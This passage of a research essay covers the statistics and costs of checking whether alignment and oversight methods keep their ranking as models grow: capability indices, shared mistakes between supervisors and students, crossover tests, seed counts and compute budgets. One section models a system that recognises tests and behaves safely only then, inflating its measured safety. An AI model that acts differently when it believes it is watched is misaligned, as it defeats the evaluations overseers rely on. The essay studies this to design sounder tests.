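To test the effect of model family, researchers would fill the same grid with models from another developer, chosen by score rather than size. To test the effect of parameter count, they would need models of different sizes with equal capability. Within one family, they could stop a large model's pretraining when it matches a finished smaller model in capability, though the two may still have different strengths. Liu and Alahi did something similar with their AlexNet teacher. Researchers could also lower a judge's capability without changing its weights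 by limiting how much it reasons before answering.

### Measuring capability without counting weights

Raw accuracy is a poor scale for such a grid because equal differences in percentage points can correspond to very different changes in odds. Most benchmarks are also too easy or too hard for many of the models in a wide comparison.

Ho and colleagues deal with both problems by estimating the capability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks together:

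score of model m on benchmark b = σ( α_b (C_m − D_b) )

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b sets how sharply scores rise with capability. On a benchmark with D_b = 1.5 and α_b = 2, models with capabilities of 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5 would score 50%, 73% and 88%. The method can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' results link the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

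The Epoch Capabilities Index applies this approach to regularly updated data, on a different numerical scale. It's useful when developers don't disclose model sizes. Chen and colleagues used it to show that the agent in their production-model search, Claude Sonnet 5, was weaker than the model it worked on, an early Claude Opus 4.8 checkpoint. They scored 156 and 158 respectively. This gap is narrow, so the search provides little evidence about agents working on models far more capable than themselves.

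Ruan and colleagues allow for more than one kind of capability. They collected eight benchmark scores for 77 models from 21 families and looked for the combinations that best explained the differences. One combination, close to a general average, explained nearly 80% of the variation, and three explained about 97%. Within a family, each capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

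S = θ log C + ν

θ and ν differ between families because some families turn compute into capability more efficiently than others. Ruan and colleagues assume that models with the same capabilities will do equally well on a harder task, whatever family they come from. They call the resulting trends observational scaling laws because fitting them requires only existing models.

They used these trends to predict how much two techniques would help on grade-school maths. In the first, the model writes out its reasoning. In the second, it does this five times and the most common answer is used. They fitted curves to 47 models with no more training compute than Llama 2 7B, then predicted the results of 30 larger ones. Predictions based on capability were more accurate than those based on compute or parameter count. As models improved, the benefit of written reasoning grew substantially, while the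 benefit of voting grew by less.

Researchers could plot two alignment methods on the same axis and see whether their curves cross, using dozens of models instead of the three or four sizes in a typical family. Prompting 77 models is easy, but a method that changes the weights needs a training run for each one.

### What a single number leaves out

Two models with the same index score can have different strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models fixed real software bugs better than their overall capability predicted, but did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. A Claude judge and a Gemini debater with equal index scores might therefore have a wide gap on one task and none on another. For an oversight experiment, the gap on the task itself is a better measure, and the index can help check whether that gap generalises.

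The index also depends on which benchmarks go into it and how they are scored. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would almost double its weight, even though the questions would be the same. Using Li's strict scores as the capability axis would have placed the untrained 3B model below the 0.5B one.

### Which mistakes two models share

Even a perfect capability score would count a model's mistakes without showing which ones they are. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether this matters when a weak model teaches a strong one. They measure similarity as

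κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two models would agree, given their accuracies, if their mistakes were unrelated. On true-or-false questions, two models with 90% accuracy would both be right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, so their expected agreement is 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full measure uses the probabilities the models give to each answer.

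Goel and colleagues paired four supervisors of 1B to 3B parameters with three students of 7B to 9B, and trained all twelve pairs on 15 language tasks using the confidence loss. The students averaged 75.1% before training and 82.5% afterwards. The supervisors, which had already been fine-tuned on the tasks, averaged 79.2%. Before training, the "strong" students were therefore worse on average than their "weak" supervisors, another case in which the larger models were not the more capable ones.

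Students gained more when their mistakes differed more from their supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but part of this is the effect of the accuracy gap, because similarity tends to be low when the gap is wide. After controlling for the gap, the correlation was −0.35 (p < 0.01). Squaring that figure suggests that similarity explains about 12% of the variation in gains that the gap doesn't. The effect is modest, but student-supervisor pairs with equal gaps can't be treated as interchangeable.

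Goel and colleagues think a supervisor passes on knowledge that the student lacks. The weakly supervised student correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right and a student trained on true labels got wrong. Some of those correct answers may be due to chance, since retraining the same student with a new seed would also change some of its answers. The study is correlational, and they note that testing for a causal effect would require making one model less similar to the other without making it less capable, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

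A judge's similarity to the models it evaluates can also distort a comparison. When Qwen2.5-72B marked written answers to hard questions, it accepted 71% from Qwen2.5-7B and 67% from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B got 41% right and Llama-3.1-70B got 51%. All nine judges in the study favoured models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after allowing for accuracy. In the debate experiments of Kenton and colleagues, the debaters and three of the four judges came from Google, so changing the judge could change both its ability and its similarity to the debaters.

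The effect of model family may change as models improve. Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models from different developers made more similar mistakes. If supervisors and students also make more similar mistakes as they improve, experiments on today's small models will overstate how much future students can learn. But the study compared models of similar accuracy, so it doesn't show what happens to pairs with a wide capability gap.

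### From tested models to untested ones

Researchers run scaling checks to learn about systems they can't test yet. It takes five premises to infer from the experiments of Burns and colleagues that the confidence loss will beat plain training when people supervise models far more capable than themselves.

1. *The lead is real in the tested range.* At the widest gap it was very large, so this premise is well supported there.
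2. *The lead depends on something that will keep growing.* The student's level and the gap grew together, and the largest students also trained with a stronger version of the loss. It isn't clear which of these produced the lead.
3. *The dependence continues beyond the largest tested model.* Burns and colleagues kept GPT-4 out of their method development, and the loss still worked on it, so the method has passed one such step. Trends can bend, though. Ho and colleagues show that a straight line fitted to frontier capabilities in September 2024 would have underestimated the next year's progress, probably because reasoning models arrived.
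4. *No other difference reverses the order.* All the models shared an architecture and pretraining data, and small models supplied the labels. People may make different kinds of mistakes, and future training methods may give models different tendencies.
5. *The score still measures what matters.* The experiments scored accuracy on questions with known answers. In the real case, nobody will have an answer key.

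If each premise has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, there is a 59% chance that all five are true. If one were false, the conclusion could still be true, but the experiments would no longer be a reason to believe it. Testing more model sizes helps test the premises about the lead and its trend, but it does little for the others, which need new model families, human supervisors and different tests.

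### When a stronger model fails in a new way

A model may become able to do something that no smaller model could, and this can invalidate the comparison. Recognising tests is the most awkward example, because a model that knows it is being tested can behave well only then. Suppose it recognises a share q of the tests, always behaves safely in those, and otherwise behaves safely t% of the time. Its measured score is

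100q + (1 − q)t

Suppose method A produces a model with t = 80 and method B produces one with t = 70. In small models that recognise no tests, A leads by ten points. If the large model trained with B recognises half the tests and the one trained with A recognises none, B scores 85 and A scores 80, so the order appears to reverse even though A is still safer in use. Chen and colleagues guarded against this in their search on the Opus checkpoint by rejecting any method that made the model more aware of being tested.

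A trend over several sizes can give more warning of a reversal than a result at one size. Suppose method A leads method B by 12, 9, 6 and 3 points at four sizes, each four times the last. A test at any one of these sizes would show only that A is ahead, but a line through all four reaches zero at the next size. Forecasts further out are less certain. If each measured lead has a standard error of 2 points, the forecast for the next size has a standard error of about 2.4. Three steps out, at 64 times the largest tested model, the forecast is a 6-point lead for B, with a standard error of about 4.1. That is too uncertain to conclude that the ranking will reverse, even assuming the trend stays linear.

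Extrapolating a trend from several model sizes doesn't always improve decisions, either. In the work on pretraining data, it was no better for choosing datasets than ranking them at one size with the same compute. But the researchers could check those choices at 1B parameters. When the target model doesn't exist yet, a ranking at one size doesn't show whether the lead is growing or shrinking.

Some failures that seem to appear suddenly may also be predictable from weaker models. Ruan and colleagues re-examined abilities, such as unscrambling words, that other researchers had described as emerging abruptly in large models. When they plotted performance against capability for many models, it followed smooth curves, and they could often predict the rise from models that did only slightly better than guessing. Researchers might be able to predict test recognition in the same way if they measured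 it at every model size when comparing alignment methods.

Extrapolation only works for failures that people have thought to measure. Chen and colleagues point out that some problems have no benchmark because they are new at the frontier or were too minor in weaker models to seem worth testing. Others may appear only when an agent works for days. The researchers suggest training a model on the records of past model generations to forecast which failures the next one will have. That model would also be extrapolating, with only a few generations to learn from.

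## How to design a test for rank reversal

Many reported reversals rest on one or a few training runs per method, and noise alone can produce such reversals. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) notes that repeated seeds are uncommon in large pretraining comparisons, and that two recent ones at 1B to 8B parameters used a single run per method. Suppose method A is truly three points better than method B at every size, and each method's score varies between seeds with a standard deviation of two points. One run of A will beat one run of B about 86% of the time. If researchers run each method once at each of two sizes, the order will seem to reverse about a quarter of the time.

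### A lead can change without reversing

A statistical model separates the possible causes of a score. For method m at size s, it is

y = μ + a_m + b_s + c_ms + u + e

Here μ is the overall average, a_m is the method's average advantage across sizes, and b_s is how much a size raises or lowers every method's score. The interaction, c_ms, is the extra amount that one method gains or loses at one size. The last two terms are noise, u from the training seed and e from the choice of test questions. Subtracting B's score from A's at the same size removes μ and b_s:

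D(s) = (a_A − a_B) + (c_As − c_Bs) + noise

A significant interaction between method and model size is evidence that one method's lead over another changes with size, which is necessary for a reversal but not sufficient. Suppose method A leads method B by 10 points on the small model and by 4 on the large one, and each lead has a standard error of 1.26 points. The change of 6 points has a standard error of about 1.8 (1.26 × √2), so it is highly significant, yet A is ahead at both sizes. With two sizes, the order reverses only if half the change in the lead is bigger than the average lead. Here, half the change is 3 points and the average lead is 7.

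Medical researchers make the same distinction. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* gives the example of tamoxifen, which is better than no drug for early breast cancer whether or not the tumour has oestrogen receptors, but helps more when it does.

Interactions also depend on the units, as the effects of jailbreak defences do. If A and B score 60% and 50% on a small model and 95% and 90% on a large one, A's lead falls from 10 points to 5, but the ratio of A's odds to B's rises from 1.5 to 2.1. A ranks above B in either unit, because a higher percentage always means higher odds.

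### The test for a reversal

Gail and Simon published a test for reversals in 1985, for clinical trials in which one of two treatments might work better for some patients and worse for others. They called such a reversal a qualitative or crossover interaction.

For two model sizes, the test is simple. Divide each measured lead by its standard error to get z. The order reverses, at the 5% significance level, if the two values of z have opposite signs and both are further from zero than 1.645. As Hudson and Shojaie (2020), in *Statistical Inference for Qualitative Interactions with Applications to Precision Medicine*, explain, the p-value is

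p = ½ P(χ²₁ > z²), using the smaller z²

which is the ordinary one-sided p-value of the weaker lead. With z = +4.0 at one size and −2.0 at the other, p is 0.023, and making the 4.0 any larger would not change it.

The threshold is 1.645 rather than the more familiar 1.96 because, in the worst case, only an error in one direction can produce a false reversal. In that case, A has an enormous lead at one size and the methods are truly tied at the other. A false reversal then occurs if the tied comparison favours B by more than 1.645 standard errors, which happens 5% of the time. If the methods are tied at both sizes, the two comparisons must pass the threshold in opposite directions, and the probability is only 2 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.5%.

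The test is therefore very cautious when both leads are small. In *Testing Sign Congruence Between Two Parameters*, Miller, Molinari and Stoye (2024) found a test without this weakness, but it can declare a reversal when both measured leads are almost exactly zero, and they advise against using it. The errors at the two sizes may be correlated if both use the same test questions. The paper shows that the 1.645 cutoff remains valid unless that correlation is below about −0.75.

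The apparent reversal between SFT and DPO in Li's experiments is a useful test case. DPO trailed SFT at 1.5B and led at 7B. The 7B gap was smaller relative to noise, so it is the one to test. The seed bug made the repeated 7B runs identical, so the noise has to be estimated from the 1.5B runs, which suggest a standard error of about 2.3 points. DPO's 7B lead is 7.4 points under strict scoring (p ≈ 0.0007) and 4.7 points under lenient scoring (p ≈ 0.02). Five methods make ten pairs, so the 5% significance threshold is divided by ten, to 0.005. If 7B runs are no noisier than 1.5B runs, the reversal passes only under strict scoring.

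### How many training runs

If scores have a standard deviation of σ between seeds and each method is run with n seeds, the standard error of one method's lead over another is σ√(2/n). For σ = 2 points and five seeds, the standard error is 2 × √0.4, or 1.26 points.

Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference. A true lead of 3 points is 2.37 standard errors, so the measured lead will exceed the threshold of 1.645 standard errors about 77% of the time. To detect a reversal, the experiment has to detect a lead at both model sizes. If A leads by 3 points on the small model and B leads by 3 points on the large one, the probability of detecting both leads is 0.77², or 59%.

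Even that is optimistic, because it assumes the researchers know σ. If they estimate it from the ten runs at each size, the threshold rises to 1.86, and power falls to 70% at one size and 49% at both, so an experiment with twenty training runs would miss about half of all reversals this large. With three seeds per method, the experiment would detect only 20% of them, and it would need nine to detect more than 80%.

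Larger models may be even noisier. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the standard deviation between seeds was about 4.4 points for a 35B model fine-tuned with LoRA, larger than the effect of any data or recipe change the study tried. With that much noise, a test with five seeds per method would detect the same reversal about 8% of the time. The 4.4 figure is a rough estimate from three seeds of one configuration. Other scores, including how often the model reasoned in the requested language, barely varied between those seeds, so researchers need to measure noise separately for each score.

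Repeating the largest runs may not be feasible. To find a substitute, Heineman and colleagues trained twenty 1B models, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. They found that when scores on a benchmark varied more across these runs, they also fluctuated more between the last few checkpoints of a single run (R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order). Those fluctuations can show which benchmarks are too noisy to use at the large size, but they aren't a direct estimate of σ, and nobody has shown that the relationship holds for short fine-tuning runs.

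Reinforcement learning can need far more repeats. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games. Studies on this benchmark mostly used three or five runs and compared median scores across games. Agarwal and colleagues found that reliable medians would take 50 to 100 runs, and that one algorithm was probably better than a rival that had beaten it in published results. The interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores, needed far fewer runs than the median.

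### What the test questions add

A benchmark is a sample of the questions its makers could have asked. If the conclusion is to hold for other questions of the same kind, the standard error has to include that sampling too. Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formulas. Let x_A and x_B be the two methods' chances of answering a given question correctly, averaged over seeds. With N questions, the choice of questions contributes

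[ Var(x_A) + Var(x_B) − 2 Cov(x_A, x_B) ] / N

to the variance of the lead. The covariance is positive if both methods find the same questions hard, and subtracting it is the benefit of pairing, which means comparing the methods question by question.

Suppose the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that each variance is 1/12. Without pairing, the choice of questions adds a standard error of 1.12 points on a benchmark with 1,319 questions, the size of GSM8K. If the two methods' chances have a 0.5 correlation, pairing reduces this to 0.79 points. The table combines each figure with the seed error by adding the squares, and treats σ as known.

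| Errors included | Standard error of the lead | Power at one size | Power at both sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five seeds | 1.26 | 77% | 59% |
| Five seeds and questions, paired | 1.49 | 64% | 41% |
| Five seeds and questions, not paired | 1.69 | 55% | 30% |

Pairing needs no extra runs, only a record of which questions each model got right.

(Miller works through the same example and says that pairing cuts the variance from 1/6 to 1/9. The formula gives 1/12. With that correction, the number of questions needed to detect a 3-point difference 80% of the time falls from Miller's 969 to 727, before counting any noise from seeds.)

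Some benchmarks have fewer independent questions than they seem to. DROP, a reading test, asks several questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. When Miller accounted for this, the standard error on DROP tripled.

A longer benchmark doesn't make up for too few training runs. Even with unlimited questions, the standard error in this example would be 1.26 points. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) treats the training seed, rather than the question, as the unit of replication. It pairs runs that share a seed and uses a permutation test, which compares the observed total difference with the totals from every possible swap of labels within the pairs. Five pairs allow only 32 arrangements, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, which misses the usual 0.05 threshold however large the difference.

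### The claim of 80% power

Li compared 20 preference losses at 1.5B parameters and states that five seeds per method give 80% power to detect effects of one point or more. A one-point effect corresponds to a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation) of 0.8.

With d = 0.8 and five seeds per method, the expected lead is 0.8 × √2.5, or 1.26 standard errors. With ten runs in total, a two-sided test at the 5% level requires a lead of 2.31 standard errors for significance, so the power is about 20%, not 80%. Li's correction for 19 comparisons raises the threshold to about 4.3 standard errors and cuts the power to about 2%. Reaching 80% power would take 26 seeds per method without the correction and about 50 with it.

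A one-point difference corresponds to a d of 0.8 only if the standard deviation is 1.25 points, but DPO's was 2.27. If other methods vary as much, a one-point difference is a d of 0.44, and the power is about 10% without the correction and under 1% with it. With the correction, five seeds give 80% power only for differences of about 7.7 points or more, so the finding that no variant beat DPO is weak evidence against smaller improvements. These calculations also assume five independent runs, but the seed bug may have kept the runs for some of the losses from being independent.

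### Twenty equally good methods

If instead all 20 losses were equally good and only noise separated them, each would have a 1 in 20 chance of coming first at any size. The large model would then have a different winner from the small one in 95% of experiments, and about half of the 190 pairs would change order.

The reversal test removes most of these false alarms, but its error rate for two tied methods is 0.5%, so it would still produce about one false reversal among 190 pairs. A correction for multiple comparisons deals with this. The simplest, Bonferroni's, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Holm's method gives the same protection with more power. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails. With three tests and p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, the thresholds are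 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so all three pass. Only the first would pass under Bonferroni's correction.

Every correction for multiple comparisons reduces power, so it helps to run fewer tests. A team that only wants to know whether its preferred method keeps its lead over the main alternative has one pair to test, and should specify that pair before it starts.

### How far a ranking can be trusted

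An interval for each method's rank shows which places in a ranking are secure, which a list ordered by score does not. *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) describes how to build one. If b of the M methods are significantly better than a given method and w are significantly worse, that method's rank lies between b + 1 and M − w.

Li lists the score of every corrected run at 1.5B, including three for each method trained on fixed data, which is enough to calculate the intervals. *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (2018) shows that Tukey's test, a standard procedure, can produce intervals that are all correct at once 95% of the time. If all five methods are equally noisy, the test requires a difference of 3.9 points to rank one method above another.

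| Method | Average GSM8K score | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.4 | 1 to 3 |
| IPO | 52.2 | 1 to 4 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 1 to 4 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 2 to 4 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 5 |

SFT, IPO and KTO could each be the best of the five methods. Only SimPO's last place is certain. These intervals leave out the error from test questions. They also assume equal noise across methods, which is doubtful because KTO and SimPO varied much more than IPO. At 7B, the two runs of each method were copies, so we can't calculate intervals to compare with these.

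(Li's standard deviations for these runs divide by the number of runs, where the usual estimate divides by one less. With three seeds that makes them 18% too small. For DPO at 3B, with two seeds, the reported 2.0 points should be 2.8.)

A question about the whole order calls for intervals that are all correct at once. A question about one method, such as whether it is in the top three, needs only narrower intervals that are each correct 95% of the time. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) adds that the data may support only a partial order, in which some methods are clearly above others and the rest can't be separated. The data at 1.5B support only a partial order of this kind.

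The width of an interval also depends on what the ranking is supposed to generalise to. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, ranked 15 models on MMLU, using 57 subjects and 100 prompt wordings, and analysed the same scores in two ways. When they treated every answer as a separate observation, each model had its own rank. When they treated the subjects as a sample from all possible subjects, the intervals overlapped, and any of three models could have ranked fourth.

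### The cost of choosing wrongly

Someone who uses small models to choose a method cares less about the number of reversals than about how much they lose. Regret measures this:

regret = best score on the large model − large-model score of the method that won on the small model

A reversal between two nearly equal methods causes almost no regret. SFT was the best of Li's five fixed-data methods at 1.5B, but at 7B it scored 76.4% under strict scoring, 9.4 points below SimPO. Picking one of the five at random would have given an average regret of 4.3 points. Under lenient scoring, the regret was 4.7 points for SFT and 2.6 for a random pick. For this set of methods, choosing by the 1.5B results was therefore worse than picking at random. These figures are uncertain because each method has only one distinct result at 7B.

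Noise inflates regret because the best score on the large model is partly luck, so regret will average more than zero even when the methods are equally good. One remedy is to use some of the large runs to identify the best method and the others to measure how far ahead it is.

### Evidence that a ranking holds

A test with 49% power to detect a reversal of a given size will miss one of that size about half the time, so failing to find a reversal is not evidence of stability. A lead that is significant on the small model but not on the large one is also not enough to show that the lead changed. If the leads are 3 and 2 points, each with a standard error of 1.26, only the first is significant, but the one-point difference between them is well within the noise. *Statistical aspects of prognostic factor studies in oncology* describes researchers making this mistake with groups of patients.

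Hudson and Shojaie explain that a lost advantage is hard to prove because no amount of data can show that a difference is exactly zero. The practical solution is to choose a margin below which a difference doesn't matter, then test whether the true difference lies inside it (an equivalence test). Neuhof and Benjamini use a margin of 2 points as an example. With that margin, 90% confidence intervals for A's lead at each model size support these conclusions.

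| A's lead on the small model | A's lead on the large model | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Interval above 0 | Interval below 0 | The order reverses |
| Interval above 0 | Interval above 0 | The order holds |
| Interval above 2 | Interval between −2 and 2 | A loses its advantage |
| Any other combination | | Undecided, or a difference too small to matter |

The interval is 90% because it leaves out 5% at each end, which matches the one-sided threshold of 1.645. The first row is the reversal test in another form. Agarwal and colleagues advise reporting intervals instead of verdicts of "significant" or "not significant", partly because a verdict doesn't show the size of the effect. Publishing both intervals gives readers the verdict and the size.

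Proving that two methods are equivalent takes many runs. With five seeds and a standard deviation of 2, the interval extends about 2.1 points either side of the measured lead, so it would not fit inside the equivalence margin even if the two averages were identical. If the methods are truly equal, an experiment needs about 18 seeds per method to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence. Most experiments that report a lost advantage are far too small to show that the advantage is gone.

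### Equal tuning at every size

None of these tests can correct for unequal tuning. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, compared two text classifiers, each with 50 random choices of settings, and estimated the best score a researcher could expect after n tries. If F(v) is the share of tries that scored v or less and F(<v) the share that scored less than v, the estimate is

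Σ v · [ F(v)ⁿ − F(<v)ⁿ ], summed over the observed scores v

Suppose four tries of method A scored 50, 60, 70 and 80, and four tries of method B scored 66, 68, 70 and 72. A researcher who tries each method once can expect 65 from A and 69 from B. A researcher who tries each twice and keeps the better score can expect 71.3 from A and 70.3 from B, which reverses the ranking. In the real comparison, logistic regression was better for researchers with fewer than ten tries, and a neural network was better for those with more.

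Researchers usually try fewer hyperparameter settings on large models because each run takes longer. If they try twenty settings at 1B and two at 7B, method A could win at 1B and method B at 7B even if model size had no effect on the ranking. Each method therefore needs the same number of settings at every size, with the search range adjusted to the size. Dodge and colleagues recommend plotting the expected best score against the number of settings tried, which would show whether the winner depends on that number.

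### A protocol

1. *Write the analysis plan first.* It should name the pairs of methods, the main score, the margin and the correction for multiple tests. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* advises that differences between subgroups are far more convincing if researchers predicted them. Even the choice of test can matter. On the trial data that Gail and Simon analysed, their own test gives p = 0.088, while a newer one described in *Simultaneous directional inference* (2023) gives 0.040.

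2. *Run a pilot to measure the noise.* A few seeds of one method at each size give a rough σ, which determines how many seeds the experiment needs. If the answer is more than the team can run, it should test fewer methods, not use fewer seeds.

3. *Use at least three sizes from one family.* A reversal between two sizes could come from a quirk of one model. For three or more sizes, Gail and Simon's test adds up z² over the sizes where A leads, does the same for those where B leads, and takes the smaller total. With three sizes, it has to exceed 4.23. If z is +2.5, +1.5 and −2.2, the totals are 8.5 and 4.84, so the order reverses somewhere (p = 0.036). Software such as SAS's *The FREQ Procedure* includes this test.

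4. *Tune every method equally at each size.* Tuning should use separate validation questions, and the final runs should use new seeds, so that a lucky tuning run doesn't count towards the result.

5. *Check that the seeds work.* Two runs with different seeds should see the data in a different order and end with different losses. Identical scores to two decimal places are a warning sign. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the reverse can also happen, because some graphics-card calculations vary even when the seed is fixed.

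6. *Score every model in several ways.* These should include a strict and a lenient reading of the same answers, and at least one measure that works differently. In the Atari experiments, the order of the algorithms changed with the way of averaging the same scores. A reversal that appears on only one measure is a finding about that measure until someone explains it.

7. *Publish every run.* The scores should be available for each seed and question, including runs that failed. Other researchers can then pair the questions, apply a different margin or combine the results with their own. The rank intervals for the 1.5B models were possible only because Li published the individual scores.

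## What a scaling check costs

A scaling check on models of up to 7B parameters can cost a few hundred dollars, even with enough random seeds to detect a ranking reversal of a few points. At 64B it can cost a few thousand, if the runs are short and the training data are fixed. Long reinforcement-learning runs cost hundreds of times more. For the most capable commercial models, the main obstacle is access to the weights, not money.

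### What the studies spent

GPUs are the processors that train language models, and the cost of most experiments depends mainly on how many GPU hours they need. In mid-October 2026, an hour on an H100, the chip Li used, cost $2.74 in transactions, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* starts at $6.62 in late 2023. Supply is less dependable than price, since on-demand H100s sold out in February 2026 and were still unavailable in April.

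The largest interpretability cost is for *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), which released more than 400 SAEs for Gemma 2 models of 2B to 27B. The project used over 20% as much compute as training GPT-3, which would take about 44,000 H100-hours at 40% of the chips' top speed. The table uses a price of $3 an hour for H100s and $3.68 for the GB200s that Khatri and colleagues used. The GB200 price is SemiAnalysis' April 2026 figure for the closely related B200.

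| Work | GPU-hours | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Li, some 240 runs at 0.5B to 7B | 235 | $705 |
| Wen and colleagues, agent search with a 4B student | Not published | $18,000, including the agents |
| Khatri and colleagues, one 16,000-hour run at 8B | 16,000 | $59,000 |
| Lieberum and colleagues, the main SAE release | At least 44,000 | $130,000 |
| Khatri and colleagues, whole study | Over 400,000 | $1.5 million |

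Ten runs at 7B and nine online runs at 0.5B account for most of Li's bill. They took 112 of about 176 training hours, while the 100 runs that compared DPO variants took 30. Because of the seed bug, half of the 7B runs duplicated the other half, so about $87 was spent on runs that added no information.

Khatri and colleagues controlled their costs by working in stages. They tried each design choice for 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, at about $13,000 to $15,000, and did longer runs only for changes that proved stable. But a short first stage can discard an option that would do better in a longer run. Their larger batch overtakes the smaller one at roughly 38,000 GPU-hours, and running both that far would cost about $280,000.

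Howe and colleagues published formulas for their compute but no total. The formulas show that finding attacks takes most of the compute in adversarial training. In each round, the strong attack searched for 200 hostile inputs, averaging about 36 steps per input and trying 128 candidates at each step. That is about 920,000 forward passes, while the model trained on only 1,000 examples per round. A forward pass takes a third of the compute of training on the same text, so the search could take up to 300 times as much compute as the training. Reusing the computation for the unchanged start of each prompt reduces this. That was no longer possible when the hostile text moved to the start of the prompt, and Howe and colleagues ran that test with only one seed.

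Giving larger models fewer rounds didn't fully equalise the compute, because every model got at least five. A 12B model with five rounds still takes about 7.5 times the compute of a 1B model with eight.

SAEs add a separate storage cost. Lieberum and colleagues saved about 20 pebibytes of activations (over 20 million gigabytes) because storing them for 10 to 100 days typically cost at most a tenth as much as recomputing them. A second SAE design could train on the same files, so comparing two designs costs less than twice as much as testing one. Small comparisons cost far less. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), training one SAE on a language model took about 24 hours on an A100, an older chip than the H100. At that speed, training four designs at three widths with three seeds each would take 864 hours and cost under $2,600, even at the H100 price.

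### Four methods at four sizes

This budget uses the 6ND estimate of training compute, with N parameters and D tokens. Suppose each run trains on 100 million tokens, a GPU performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second (about 40% of an H100's top speed) and an hour costs $3. One run at 64B then takes

6 × (64 × 10⁹) × 10⁸ = 3.84 × 10¹⁹ operations

which is 96,000 seconds, or 26.7 GPU-hours, and costs $80. The table prices four methods with five seeds each.

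| Model size | Cost per run | Cost of 20 runs | Share of the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | $1.25 | $25 | 1% |
| 4B | $5 | $100 | 5% |
| 16B | $20 | $400 | 19% |
| 64B | $80 | $1,600 | 75% |
| Total | | $2,125 | |

The largest size takes three quarters of the money because each size is four times the last and every run uses the same amount of data. If the data grew in proportion to the model, as in the comparisons of pretraining datasets, each size would cost sixteen times as much as the last and the largest would take 94% of the money.

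Savings therefore have to come from the 64B runs, so the plans below keep all four methods and five seeds at the smaller sizes. The last column assumes a standard deviation of 2 points across seeds.

| Runs at 64B | Total bill | Chance of detecting a 3-point lead at 64B |
|---|---|---|
| Four methods, five seeds | $2,125 | 77% |
| Four methods, two seeds | $1,165 | 44% |
| Two methods, five seeds | $1,325 | 77% |
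| Two methods, nine seeds | $1,965 | 94% |
| None | $525 | – |

Dropping two methods saves almost as much as dropping three seeds and doesn't make the remaining comparison noisier. But one of the dropped methods might have overtaken the others. One compromise is to keep the method that leads at 16B and the one that gained on it fastest between 1B and 16B.

Tuning can cost more than the final runs. Trying ten settings for each method at each size, with one run per setting, would add $4,250.

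The formula also assumes that the GPUs stay busy, and in short runs they may not. Li's SFT run at 7B used at most about 600,000 tokens, which should take about a minute at the speed assumed here. It took five and a half hours, while a 3B run took 12 minutes. Loading and saving the model would hardly take five hours, and Li doesn't explain the jump. It would be sensible to time a short run at each size before relying on a budget like this one.

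### Generation and judging

Online reinforcement learning takes more compute because the model has to generate its own training data. In Li's study, SGRPO took 46 times as long as SFT at 0.5B and about 6 times as long at 1.5B. It also used two GPUs where SFT used one, so the ratios in GPU-hours are about 92 and 12. The ratio probably doesn't fall with model size as a general rule, since the 1.5B model unexpectedly finished in less than half the time of the 0.5B one.

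A rough calculation gives a figure similar to the one at 1.5B. Generating a token takes 2N operations and training on it takes 6N, but models generate one token at a time, leaving much of the GPU idle. If generation reaches only 5% of top speed and training reaches 40%, generating an answer takes 2.7 times as long as training on it. Together they take 3.7 times as long as training alone. With four answers per problem, the total cost is about 15 times that of SFT on one answer. If one of the four methods in the budget were online, the bill would rise from $2,125 to about $9,400. A reward model or a reference model would add to that.

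Evaluation took about 60 of Li's 235 GPU-hours, with a program checking the answers. Using a language model as the judge need not cost much more. If each of the 80 final models in the budget answered 1,000 prompts, a 70B judge reading 2,000 tokens per answer would need about 16 GPU-hours, or $47. Human judges at $1 an answer (an invented rate) would cost $80,000, far more than the training.

Attacks can also make evaluation require a lot of compute. Howe and colleagues tested models on up to 500 inputs with as many as 128 attack steps each. One such test takes about nine times as many forward passes as the search in an average training round.

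### Memory, model families and shared code

Full fine-tuning with the usual optimiser needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, for the weights, their gradients and the optimiser's running averages. A 3B model needs about 48 GB and fits on one 80 GB H100, but a 7B model needs about 112 GB and does not fit. A 64B model needs about 1,000 GB, or at least 13 GPUs. With LoRA, the frozen weights take only 2 bytes each, so a 64B model fits on two GPUs with a little room left. LoRA also skips about a third of the arithmetic, because it doesn't compute gradients for the frozen weights.

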